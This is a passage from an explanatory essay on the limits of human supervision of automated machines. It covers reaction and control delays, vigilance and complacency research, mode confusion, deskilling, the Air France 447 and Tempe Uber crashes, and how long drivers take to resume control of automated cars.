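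The figure of 10 bits a second is also rough. The rates in Zheng and Meister's own survey range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated that people can select and prioritise information at only 3 to 4 bits a second. Sauerbrei's objection is correct, but supervising a machine depends mostly on deliberate judgement, so the objection adds little to the estimate of a supervisor's capacity. It matters more for a pilot with his hands on the controls.

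The limit also affects people who direct software agents. *Leverage Laws* (2026) estimates that a person can tell an agent at most about 20 bits a second, the rate of speech. It says an agent can convey far more to a person, because a good diagram carries orders of magnitude more information per second than prose. But if Zheng and Meister are right, the person still uses only about ten bits of that diagram each second, and the diagram helps by making the relevant bits easy to find.

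### Steering with a delay

Reaction times describe single responses, but holding an aircraft level in gusty air takes continuous small corrections, and a delay can make them harmful. In the basic experiment that McRuer and Krendel (1974) describe in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, a display shows only the error, the gap between where the vehicle is and where it should be, and the person moves a stick to close it.

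When the stick controlled the vehicle's velocity, a professional instructor pilot moved it in proportion to the error, with a delay of 0.14 seconds. The delay rose to 0.43 seconds when the stick controlled acceleration, and the pilot then responded to how fast the error was changing. McRuer and Krendel judged these delays by eye, sliding one recording along another until they matched, but van de Kamp and colleagues used a very different method and also found longer waits for acceleration control.

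The pilot behaved differently with each vehicle, but person and vehicle together behaved much the same. McRuer's crossover model describes the combination, which Jackson, in *Measuring Human Performance with a Parameter Tracking Version of the Crossover Model*, summarises as a gain, an integration and a pure time delay:

person × machine ≈ ω_c e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

Here ω is the frequency of a disturbance in radians per second, with 2π radians to a cycle, and τ is the total delay. Dividing by jω represents how corrections add up over time (integration). The crossover frequency, ω_c, measures how strongly the person corrects. She can largely cancel disturbances well below this frequency, such as a slow drift, but has little effect on those well above it.

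She can't raise the crossover frequency as far as she likes. The integration makes each correction a quarter of a cycle late (π/2 radians), and the delay adds a further ωτ. Once the total reaches half a cycle, a correction arrives just as the motion has reversed, so it pushes the vehicle further the way it is already going. At the crossover frequency the correction is also as large as the error, and the oscillation then sustains itself. The loop is therefore stable only while

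ω_c τ < π/2

With a delay of 0.25 seconds, the crossover frequency must stay below about 6.3 radians per second, or one cycle per second. If the person steers over a radio link that adds 0.5 seconds, the limit falls to about 2.1 radians per second, or one cycle every three seconds. In practice she must stay well below these limits, because a loop close to its limit keeps oscillating long after each disturbance.

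Pilot-induced oscillation occurs when the total delay multiplied by the pilot's crossover frequency exceeds π/2, or about 1.57. Suppose a pilot with a delay of 0.25 seconds normally works at a crossover frequency of 4 radians per second, which gives a product of 1.0. Close to the runway he corrects more sharply, at 5 radians per second, and the product rises to 1.25. The aircraft is still stable. But if its control system adds 0.1 seconds of delay, the product is 1.75, and each correction enlarges the swing. A control surface that has reached its maximum speed can add such a delay just when the pilot moves the stick fastest. Although he has full authority over the aircraft, his own corrections sustain the oscillation, so he may have to relax his grip or briefly let go, which is hard to do near the ground.

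Something similar happens when nuclear plant operators control the water level in a steam generator by hand, because bubbles in the water distort the level reading and act like a delay.

People who operate a distant robot arm often avoid the oscillation with a method called "move and wait". They make a small movement, stop until they can see its result, and then make the next. This keeps the arm stable but adds a full round trip of delay to each step. Over a link with half a second of total delay, twenty steps involve ten seconds of waiting. On Mars, where a signal takes 4 to 22 minutes each way, the wait would be between 2 hours 40 minutes and almost 15 hours. The method also requires the arm and its target to stay still while the operator waits, so it would be useless for flying an aircraft.

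NASA's rover drivers therefore send the rover waypoints and a desired end state instead of steering it, and the rover uses stereo images to avoid obstacles on the way (Caldwell, Nyre-Yu and Hill, *Advances in Human-Automation Collaboration, Coordination and Dynamic Function Allocation*).

### Machines that finish first

Distance prevents people from directly steering machines on Mars, and the speed of a task on Earth can do the same even when the person is sitting in the machine. The machine times in this section are round figures for typical cases.

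| Machine | Time involved | Compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-control computer in a combat aircraft | About 0.02 seconds between corrections | Makes about six corrections before a person detects a flash |
| Protection system that shoots down rockets fired at an armoured vehicle | 0.2 seconds for a rocket to cover 60 metres at 300 metres a second | The rocket hits before an average person can press a button |
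| Automated trading program | About 50 microseconds to respond to a price | Responds more than 2,000 times before a person detects a flash |

Practice can help a person choose a response faster, but it can't remove the time that eyes, nerves and muscles need. Some combat aircraft are unstable by design, so a small error in pitch grows by itself. Mathematically, a pilot who corrects in proportion to the error can hold such an aircraft only if the error takes longer than about 0.7 times the pilot's reaction delay to double, which is about 0.17 seconds for a delay of 0.25 seconds. Skill can't overcome this limit, and a practical design needs a doubling time well above it.

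The machine has to control these tasks from moment to moment, but people can still control them through goals, limits and prior settings. The crew of the armoured vehicle can decide when to switch the protection system on and in which directions it may fire, and can keep it off while soldiers are walking alongside. The problem is less extreme for drivers taking back control of a car and for crews of air-defence batteries, who have seconds to act instead of fractions of a second.

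A stop button is a poor substitute for a limit set in advance, because a machine can act many times before a person reacts. Suppose a faulty trading program sends 1,000 orders a second and its supervisor needs two seconds to notice and stop it. It will have sent 2,000 orders by then. If she had set a cap of 100 orders beforehand, the program would have stopped after a tenth of a second, before she noticed the fault. But the cap works only if she foresaw that the program might send too many orders. If it instead sent 50 orders at absurd prices, the cap would not stop it.

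A fast machine can also make a person's control task easier. McRuer and Krendel list a spacecraft without automatic damping as an example of acceleration control, and an aircraft whose computer turns stick movements into a rate of rotation as an example of velocity control. For the instructor pilot in their experiment, changing from acceleration to velocity control cut the delay from 0.43 to 0.14 seconds, which raises the theoretical ceiling on the crossover frequency from about 3.7 to 11.2 radians per second. In such an aircraft, the computer makes the fast corrections, and the pilot effectively controls where the aircraft points but no longer controls each movement of its surfaces.

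### Where people can choose the pace

Slow judgement is enough when a decision can wait. Zheng and Meister suggest that people get by on 10 bits a second because their ancestors lived where threats and opportunities changed slowly, and that even this rate is necessary only in the worst cases. People can have a lot of control over a machine even at a very slow pace, as they do with the Mars rovers. According to Caldwell and colleagues, a large group of scientists chooses what a rover will study, and engineers check that it can do the work safely. They can communicate with it only a few times a day, but the rover does little science that people have not chosen.

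Pausing to ask a person also suits many software agents. An agent that is about to delete a customer's records can wait for approval, because the records will still be there an hour later. The delay costs money and tries people's patience, but no physical limit rules it out. The person can reply quickly, since a yes or no is only one bit, but needs time to find out enough to answer well, which the agent can provide by waiting.

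The people in charge of a machine often can't choose the pace, because an enemy or a gust of wind sets it. Competition can also set the pace. A trading firm could make its program wait for a person, but it would lose trades to firms that didn't, so only the exchange or a regulator could slow everyone down together. On a smaller scale, the organisers of some tournaments for the video game StarCraft limit software players to a rate of actions that people can sustain.

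The pace can also rise. Zheng and Meister write that engineers designed today's roads, bridges and intersections for drivers who process 10 bits a second. They expect engineers to be able to rebuild the roads for machines that process thousands of bits a second once the last human driver has retired, and they advise people to stay off the new roads.

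## Why do people lose track of a machine they are supervising?

A supervisor who is out of the loop may have plenty of time to act but not use it, because she doesn't know that anything is wrong or can't tell what. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), list four problems that can arise when a computer takes over direct control: people miss events they should act on, trust the computer too much, lose awareness of what the system is doing, and forget how to run it by hand. These problems need different remedies. A rest break may help a tired watcher, but it won't help a pilot who has misread the autopilot's mode.

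### Declining vigilance

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test to find out, and published the results in 1948. A pointer moved around a blank clock face in small jumps, one a second. Twelve times in each half hour, or once in every 150 jumps, it jumped twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to press a key. Anyone paying attention could see these double jumps, but watchers missed about 15% of them in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

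One explanation is underload, the boredom that Fitts and colleagues expected in people with too little to do. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued almost the opposite in 2008, that watching for rare events is hard mental work and uses up a limited capacity for attention. People rate such tasks as demanding and stressful. Their performance also falls faster when the signals are faint or the display changes quickly, which boredom alone doesn't easily explain. If effort is the problem, a supervisor needs rest rather than the extra tasks that would relieve underload.

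Some of the decline may occur because watchers learn that signals are rare and want stronger evidence before they press the key, rather than because their attention fades. They would then miss more signals but also raise fewer false alarms.

### Complacency

Unlike the watchers in Mackworth's test, a supervisor usually has a machine doing the job for her, and she may check it less if it has worked well so far. Researchers call this complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated it in 1993 with a simplified flight simulation. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system missed some faults, which the participants were supposed to catch. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it alternated between high and low.

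Participants had trouble when they combined watching the gauges with other work. Those who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the misses, so the task was not too hard or too dull on its own. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) points out that people usually automate one task partly to free themselves for another.

*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes a similar effect in students who moved a simulated robot arm past obstacles using three camera views. They steered it unaided, steered it along a guidance line on the screen, or let an autopilot follow the line. The students practiced for hours and completed six faultless trials. For the seventh, the researchers disabled the proximity warning and entered the wrong coordinates, so that the line led into a table. Until then, students had been fastest and most accurate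 with the autopilot, but the failure did the most harm when the autopilot was steering. Students who steered along the line themselves did only slightly worse than those with no aid. Wickens attributes the difference to people looking at the arm less when the automation did more.

Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a machine's failure doesn't prove that its supervisor was complacent. She is complacent only if she checks less often than she should, given everything else she has to do. Suppose a machine fails once in 1,000 hours and she checks it every minute. She will make 60,000 checks for each failure she finds, and each one takes her away from other work. Checking less often may be sensible for her even when it endangers others, and telling her to pay attention won't change that.

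### Losing understanding

A supervisor can look at the right display and still not understand it. Endsley and a colleague tested this in 1995 with a simulated driving task that involved choosing routes. Some participants chose alone. Others had an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, which either suggested routes, chose routes that they could approve or veto, or chose entirely by itself. Then the program failed, and everyone had to choose unaided.

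People who had used the fully automatic version took longest to decide. They had noticed the facts about as well as the others but understood less well what the facts meant. Reported workload didn't depend on the level of automation. The researchers concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively making decisions to passively receiving them. Wickens connects this with the generation effect, the finding that people remember words they produced themselves better than words they only read.

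It is less clear which part of the work keeps a person informed. Kaber and Endsley had thirty students eliminate boxes before they reached the centre of a screen, using ten ways of dividing the work between person and computer. The students dealt with the most boxes when they chose what to do and the computer helped to carry it out. But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that removing people from carrying out the actions harmed their recovery when the automation failed. The arrangement that helps most in normal operation may therefore prepare people poorly for a failure, even if they still make the decisions.

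### Mode confusion

Many machines have several modes, and the same input does different things in different modes. A person who is alert and actively giving commands can still be wrong about which mode is on.

In January 1992, an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into a mountain, killing 87 people. One knob set the descent as either an angle or a vertical speed, depending on the mode. The pilots probably meant to set an angle of 3.3 degrees, which would have been about 850 feet a minute at a typical approach speed of 145 knots, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute. The display showed "-3.3" in angle mode and "-33" in vertical speed mode. SA Technologies, Endsley's consulting firm, rightly lists the crash as only a possible mode error, because the investigators could not establish for certain what the pilots intended.

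Modes can also change as a side effect of another action. On the approach to San Francisco in 2013, the pilot of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 selected an autopilot mode that started a climb, then disconnected the autopilot and pulled back the thrust levers. Together, these actions put the automatic throttle into a mode in which it no longer controlled the speed. The crew assumed that it still did, and the aircraft slowed and struck a sea wall short of the runway. The speed was on the display, so checking it more often would have helped here, but the pilots had little reason to check something they thought the machine was handling.

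### Does more automation make the losses worse?

If people lose track because the machine does the work, they should lose track more when it does more of the work. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, predict that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance while the automation works but harms it more when the automation fails. Three of them had tested this prediction in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

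Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the analysts ranked the degrees of automation and the results within each experiment, then calculated how well the two orders agreed. A correlation of +1 means that the result always rose with automation, and −1 means that it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
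| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in normal operation is the clearest result. The workload result is borderline, with individual experiments ranging from a large drop in workload to a large rise. Awareness fell in five experiments, didn't change in four and rose in two. The analysts also counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness. The measures of awareness and performance therefore partly overlap, which makes it harder to show that lost awareness caused the poor performance.

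The losses became marked when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with normal performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90. The second figure is weaker than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and both came from researchers who helped write the meta-analysis. The boundary is plausible and fits the generation effect, but two experiments are too few to establish it.

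Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that any of this applies to real plants. By the meta-analysis's own count, only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning found no consistent pattern in these four. With more automation, normal performance was better in one, worse in another, and unchanged in two. They also ran an experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. More automation of the operating procedures improved situation awareness and left performance and workload unchanged.

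Wickens and colleagues replied that this experiment tested a failure in the plant, not in the automation. A valve failed to close, but the computer that guided the operators through their procedures kept working. It would not be surprising if a better working aid helped people deal with a broken valve, or at least did no harm. They also objected that the awareness test asked operators which measurements were important, which an expert may know without knowing their current values. Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference, and the experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure. They noted too that the operators' own ratings did suggest they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

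The first objection is the most important. Suppose a relief valve is stuck open. An aid that correctly reports this will help the crew, and the nuclear experiment suggests that more automation of this kind does them no harm. But the experiment can't show how licensed operators would cope with the different danger of an aid that wrongly reports the valve as closed. The meta-analysis covers failures of the automation itself, but mostly with students who had a few hours' training. Wickens and colleagues accept that it may not apply to complex workplaces.

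One experiment that Wickens describes comes closer to the missing test. Forty-eight people with air-traffic-control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. The first time the aid gave bad advice, which would have sent one aircraft into the path of another, they resolved far fewer conflicts than when its advice was right. The drop was much smaller for those who also had a display of the aircraft's heights. So experience doesn't protect people from the first failure. But the experiment didn't include a failure at a lower degree of automation, so it can't show that more automation made the drop larger.

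### Supervising a car

*Is drivers' situation awareness influenced by a highly automated driving scenario?* (Merat and Jamson, 2009) reports a simulator study of 39 drivers. Each followed another car, once driving by hand and once with their own car steering and controlling its speed. At three points the car in front braked hard, each time after three seconds' warning, such as a traffic light turning amber. Drivers braked 0.4 seconds after the car in front when driving by hand and 1.9 seconds after it under automation. At the simulated speed of 40 miles an hour, the extra delay meant they travelled about 27 metres further before braking.

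Merat and Jamson attribute the delay to poorer awareness and perhaps too much trust. Some of the delay may have simpler causes. Drivers under automation had their feet off the pedals, so their feet had further to move. The researchers had also told them that an alarm would sound if the car couldn't cope, so it was reasonable to wait for one.

Cars now on sale can steer and control their speed on some roads while the driver supervises, which is called partial automation or level 2. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies of partial automation, 19 of them on real roads, with 1,482 participants in total. Drivers looked away from the road more than when driving by hand, a medium-sized effect of about half a standard deviation. Their overall mental workload did not change.

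These results don't fit the simple explanation that people drift off because supervising is so easy. Drivers' response times to an extra signal, such as a light or a vibration, suggested that supervising was slightly more demanding than driving, although slow responses can also come from having too little to do. Three studies found that these responses slowed more quickly over time under automation, as expected if vigilance declines, but others found the opposite trend.

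Drivers may use automation as a chance to do something else, such as reading messages. In three simulator experiments, they did this much more often under automation. The on-road studies found no significant overall increase, and Vasta and Biondi also found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. Individual on-road studies suggest that habits take time to form. In one, ten drivers used their cars for four weeks, and they handled their phones more under automation only in the second part of the period or drive studied. In another, drivers with previous experience of partial automation did more side tasks when it was on, but the group as a whole did not. A short test with new users may therefore miss complacency in owners who have used the system for a year.

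A driver can look away more without missing a hazard. A glance at the mirror on an empty motorway carries little risk, but American guidelines treat a single glance of more than two seconds at an in-car device as a distraction. The combined results don't show how many of the extra glances were that long.

### Losing skill

Bainbridge predicted that operators who rarely intervene would lose the skill to do it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this loss of skill in doctors in a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They measured the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth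 that can become cancerous.

| Period | AI used in the examination | Examinations | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Chance would not easily explain the fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, which remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the doctors had become worse at searching, patients examined without AI were at greater risk than before the hospitals bought it.

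But the researchers observed a change over time instead of assigning some doctors to work with AI and others without it. Critics pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of examinations than they had earlier without it, which suggests that something other than lost skill may have changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have searched less carefully because they had come to expect the marks on the screen, a habit that would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

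The study is a good reason to test doctors periodically without AI, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the fall or that the doctors lost skill. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, then test all of them without it on comparable patients.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The timeline follows the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigator. Times are in UTC. The last column's sorting of events by mechanism is an interpretation that doesn't come from the report.

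| Time | Event | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| About 02:02 | The captain leaves to rest. Two co-pilots supervise the autopilot at 35,000 feet. | None yet |
| 02:10:05 | Ice crystals block the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnects. One co-pilot takes control at once. | None; the crew notice immediately |
| Next 45 seconds | He pulls the nose up, and the aircraft climbs and slows. | Lack of skill in flying by hand at that height |
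| Same period | The flight computers switch to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The other co-pilot reads out the change. | Possible mode confusion |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot applies full power but keeps the nose up. | Loss of understanding |
| About 02:11:40 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the warning soon stops. | Loss of understanding, made worse by the warning |
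| After 02:12 | The pilot briefly lowers the nose, and the warning starts again. | The same |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea. | |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The crew never kept the nose down for long enough. The stall warning may have misled them, because it stopped when the speed readings were so low that the computers rejected them as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned, as if he had done the wrong thing.

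The crew noticed the failure within seconds, so declining vigilance and complacency explain little of what happened. The speed readings recovered in about a minute, but the pilots failed to understand the situation and to fly the aircraft by hand. The BEA found that the co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, so this was not a skill they had lost. They also had little chance to learn it on the job, since airliners normally cruise on autopilot at that height. The pilot had full authority over the aircraft and working controls for more than four minutes, but he had no effective control because he did not know that it had stalled.

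### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. This timeline comes from the 2019 report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator. Again, the last column is an interpretation.

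| Seconds before impact | Event | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout the trip | The operator repeatedly looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television programme. | Complacency |
| About 6 | She looks down again. | Complacency |
| 5.6 | The car detects Herzberg. Over the next four seconds the software classifies her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and fails to predict that she will cross its path. | The operator can't notice the errors, because she isn't watching |
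| 1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is imminent, but holds back from braking for one second in case it is a false alarm. It gives no warning. | The design relies on the operator to act |
| About 1 | She looks up. | |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and begins to slow. | |
| 0.02 | She takes hold of the steering wheel. | |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. | |

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe, and a rough calculation supports this. At 44 miles an hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 57 metres to stop. To stop in time, the operator would have had to notice Herzberg about three seconds before impact, but she looked up one second before.

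The operator was looking elsewhere, whereas Mackworth's watchers were trying to see the pointer, so he measured a different problem. She was more like the participants in the 1993 flight simulation, who had other tasks and a machine that usually worked. But they had been assigned those tasks, while she had chosen hers against company rules.

The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's lack of adequate measures against complacency as a contributing factor. The company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one several months before the crash. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely looked at the recordings.

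## How long does it take a person to take back control?

In Tempe, the car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, far too late for anyone to use it. To find out how early a warning has to come, researchers measure how long people take to resume control of a machine. The takeover time runs from a request or critical event to the person's first deliberate control input. The time budget runs from the first signal that a person is needed to the moment at which action comes too late. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, call the difference the takeover buffer:

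takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

A person with a negative buffer can't act in time. The operator at the air-defence console has a budget of three seconds and needs four just to call up the second screen, so her buffer is minus one second at best.

Most measurements concern cars with conditional (level 3) automation, which lets the driver read or watch a film as long as she takes over when alerted. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself while the participant plays a game on a tablet. The car then sounds an alert to take over, often because something is blocking the lane, and the simulator records when the participant steers or brakes.

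### From the request to stable control

Gold and colleagues timed the steps of a takeover in a 2013 simulator experiment. Participants travelled at 120 km/h and had either five or seven seconds before they would hit a stationary obstacle. The table combines the averages that Liang and colleagues report with those in Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* Its last row comes from other simulator studies.

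| Step | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| Eyes leave the other task | 0.5 s |
| Hands reach the steering wheel | 1.5 s |
| First deliberate steering or braking | 2.1 s with a five-second budget, 2.9 s with seven |
| Eyes check the mirrors | About 3 s |
| Control of the car becomes fully stable | Up to 20 or 40 s |

A hand landing on the wheel moves it slightly, so experimenters need a rule for what counts as a deliberate action. They commonly require the driver to turn the wheel by more than two degrees or press the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. Liang and colleagues prefer such thresholds to measuring how long the driver takes to get physically ready, which differs little between situations and may be largely reflex.

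The table has no row for understanding because it can't be measured from the wheel or the pedals. The order of the steps suggests that understanding often comes late. Participants with five seconds acted 0.8 seconds sooner than those with seven, but they braked and steered more abruptly, and many had probably not yet checked their mirrors. A driver who swerves after 2.1 seconds without looking may hit an overtaking car, even though her takeover time would count as good.

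### What makes takeovers slower or faster

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of results, with 520 average takeover times from 129 studies and 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. Participants near the bottom of the range only had to brake when they saw a bright red stop sign, while those at the top had a one-minute countdown.

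Comparing conditions within the same study gives the best evidence of what causes the differences.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | Six or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with being alert | +1.19 s | Four or five |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s | Four or five |
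| A visual task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s | Six or more |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Four or five |
| A request, compared with none | −0.58 s | Six or more |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a light alone | −1.41 s | Four or five |

Drivers take far longer to take over when they are using a handheld device than when they are watching a film on a fixed screen, probably because they have to put the device down and move their arms. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible. The researchers found no consistent effect of age, although six of the studies compared groups whose average ages differed by about 20 to 50 years. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may drive more cautiously and take over promptly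 even when they don't have to.

The effect of the time budget is the most awkward for designers. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, found average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. Although drivers took longer when they had more time, the average time left over still grew from about 1.9 to 4.0 seconds. Much of the takeover time is therefore the driver's choice, unlike the quarter of a second that a person needs to press a button when a light appears. A driver who isn't in a hurry may adjust her seat and look around first, so designers can't assume that drivers would need as long in an emergency as they took in an experiment with a long budget, or that an average measured in an emergency allows time for looking around.

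Practice also makes the published average times shorter than a real driver's first takeover would be. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in several conditions, and people responded a second faster on their second takeover. An owner who has not had a takeover request in three months is more like a participant on the first trial. The averages also leave out people who never responded, which happened in some experiments.

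### Simulators and real roads

Almost all of these studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. Liang and colleagues compare the studies with 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall average was 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the experiments. Liang and colleagues warn manufacturers to allow for these differences when applying simulator results.

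The comparison doesn't establish that simulators make people slower. A manufacturer's test driver is usually trained and paid to watch the road, whereas most participants in the experiments were doing something else when asked to take over. If simulators were the cause, more realistic ones should give shorter times. Zhang and colleagues found averages of 2.67 seconds for simple simulators, 2.84 for intermediate ones, and 2.57 for moving simulators and real cars, but the type of simulator had no significant effect once they allowed for other factors. The 1.14 seconds is just as likely to reflect what attentive professionals can do, so a manufacturer would be unwise to expect it of a distracted customer.

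### Understanding the traffic

A driver can have her hands on the wheel and still not know what is around her. In a 2017 experiment, Lu and colleagues showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane motorway seen from the driver's seat, with four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was faster than their own car, slower, or the same speed.

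People watching clips of traffic learned which lane each car was in within about three seconds. Their estimates of how many cars there were improved with longer clips up to about seven seconds, and their estimates of where the cars were improved up to about twelve. Their judgements of relative speed were still improving at twenty seconds. This order is unsurprising, since a person has to find a car before she can watch it long enough to tell whether it is gaining on her.

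Lu, Happee and de Winter (2017), in *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving*, fitted a curve to the errors in the number of cars:

error = 0.18 e^(−0.51t) + 0.05

Here t is the viewing time in seconds, and the error is a fraction of the true number. The first term is the part of the error that more viewing time can remove, and it halves about every 1.4 seconds. At 2.72 seconds, the average takeover time, about a quarter of it remains. With six cars instead of four, this part took more than twice as long to halve. The researchers fitted the curve to only six viewing times, so it summarises the data but doesn't show that awareness must return this way.

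The experiment may overstate how long drivers need, because the other cars travelled at most 9 km/h faster or slower than the participant's car, and a car closing at 50 km/h would be much easier to notice. It probably understates the time in other ways, because participants were aged 20 to 31, had no other task to put aside, and didn't have to drive while they looked. Participants were also poor judges of their own performance, as those who felt they had too little time did not do measurably worse than the rest.

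Samuel and colleagues tested whether drivers look for hazards that have not yet appeared, such as a pedestrian who might step out from behind a parked van. Participants worked on a task inside a simulated car for more than a minute without looking at the road, then were given control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before such a hazard. According to the abstract of *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), people who had been driving all along detected nearly 40% more hazards than those given four seconds. Participants needed at least eight seconds to do as well as those who had been driving all along.

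*Take over!* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020) summarises a study in which Vlakveld and colleagues gave 50 people either four or six seconds' warning before they had to drive. All had been playing a game on a tablet. Those with four seconds looked at 29% of the hidden hazards, and those with six looked at 47%. Even attentive drivers miss some hazards of this kind, so the short warning doesn't account for all of the 53% that the six-second group missed. But the two extra seconds clearly helped, and both groups had longer than the 2.72 seconds people typically take to start steering or braking.

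A driver may not need to know all the surrounding traffic to choose a response, though. Lu and colleagues repeated the video experiment in 2020 with a car stopped directly ahead in some clips. This time participants also had to choose between swerving left, swerving right, only braking, and doing nothing. Those who could reconstruct the traffic accurately were only somewhat better at choosing. The stopped car made little difference to how well people knew the rest of the scene, except in the one-second clips, where it seems to have kept them from looking in the mirror.

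The seven seconds that researchers often quote is the time a driver needs to form a reasonable picture of the surrounding traffic, and some takeovers require less. If the lane ahead is blocked and nobody is close behind, braking is right whatever is happening in the next lane. To change lanes, however, the driver must know the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, which take the longest to learn.

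### Why an average is the wrong figure to design for

Whether a five-second warning leaves a comfortable margin depends on how long the slow drivers take to regain control, even if the average is 2.72 seconds. Takeover times are skewed, with many fairly quick responses and a long tail of slow ones. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape.

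The calculation also needs a standard deviation, which measures how much drivers differ. Zhang and colleagues give 1.45 seconds, but that is the spread between the averages of different groups, not between individual drivers. The individual experiments that Liang and colleagues list have standard deviations from 0.80 to 1.84 seconds, so 1.5 is a reasonable assumption. With a mean m of 2.72 and a standard deviation s of 1.5, the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the logarithm are:

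σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) ≈ 0.266, so σ ≈ 0.515

μ = ln(m) − σ²/2 ≈ 0.868

The natural logarithm of seven is 1.946, which is (1.946 − 0.868)/0.515, or about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, that means about 1.8% of drivers would take longer than seven seconds. The same method gives 7.5% for five seconds and 0.3% for ten.

Even these figures are too favourable if the obstacle is a stationary car, because experimenters usually count the time budget up to the collision, and the driver has to act well before then. At 120 km/h, a car covers 33 metres a second and needs 69 metres to stop with hard braking on a dry road (8 metres per second squared). To stop in time, the driver therefore has to start braking no later than about two seconds before the collision would otherwise occur.

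| Warning before the collision | Distance at 120 km/h | Drivers who have done nothing by then | Drivers who brake too late to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 167 m | 7.5% | 35% |
| 7 s | 233 m | 1.8% | 8% |
| 10 s | 333 m | 0.3% | 1% |

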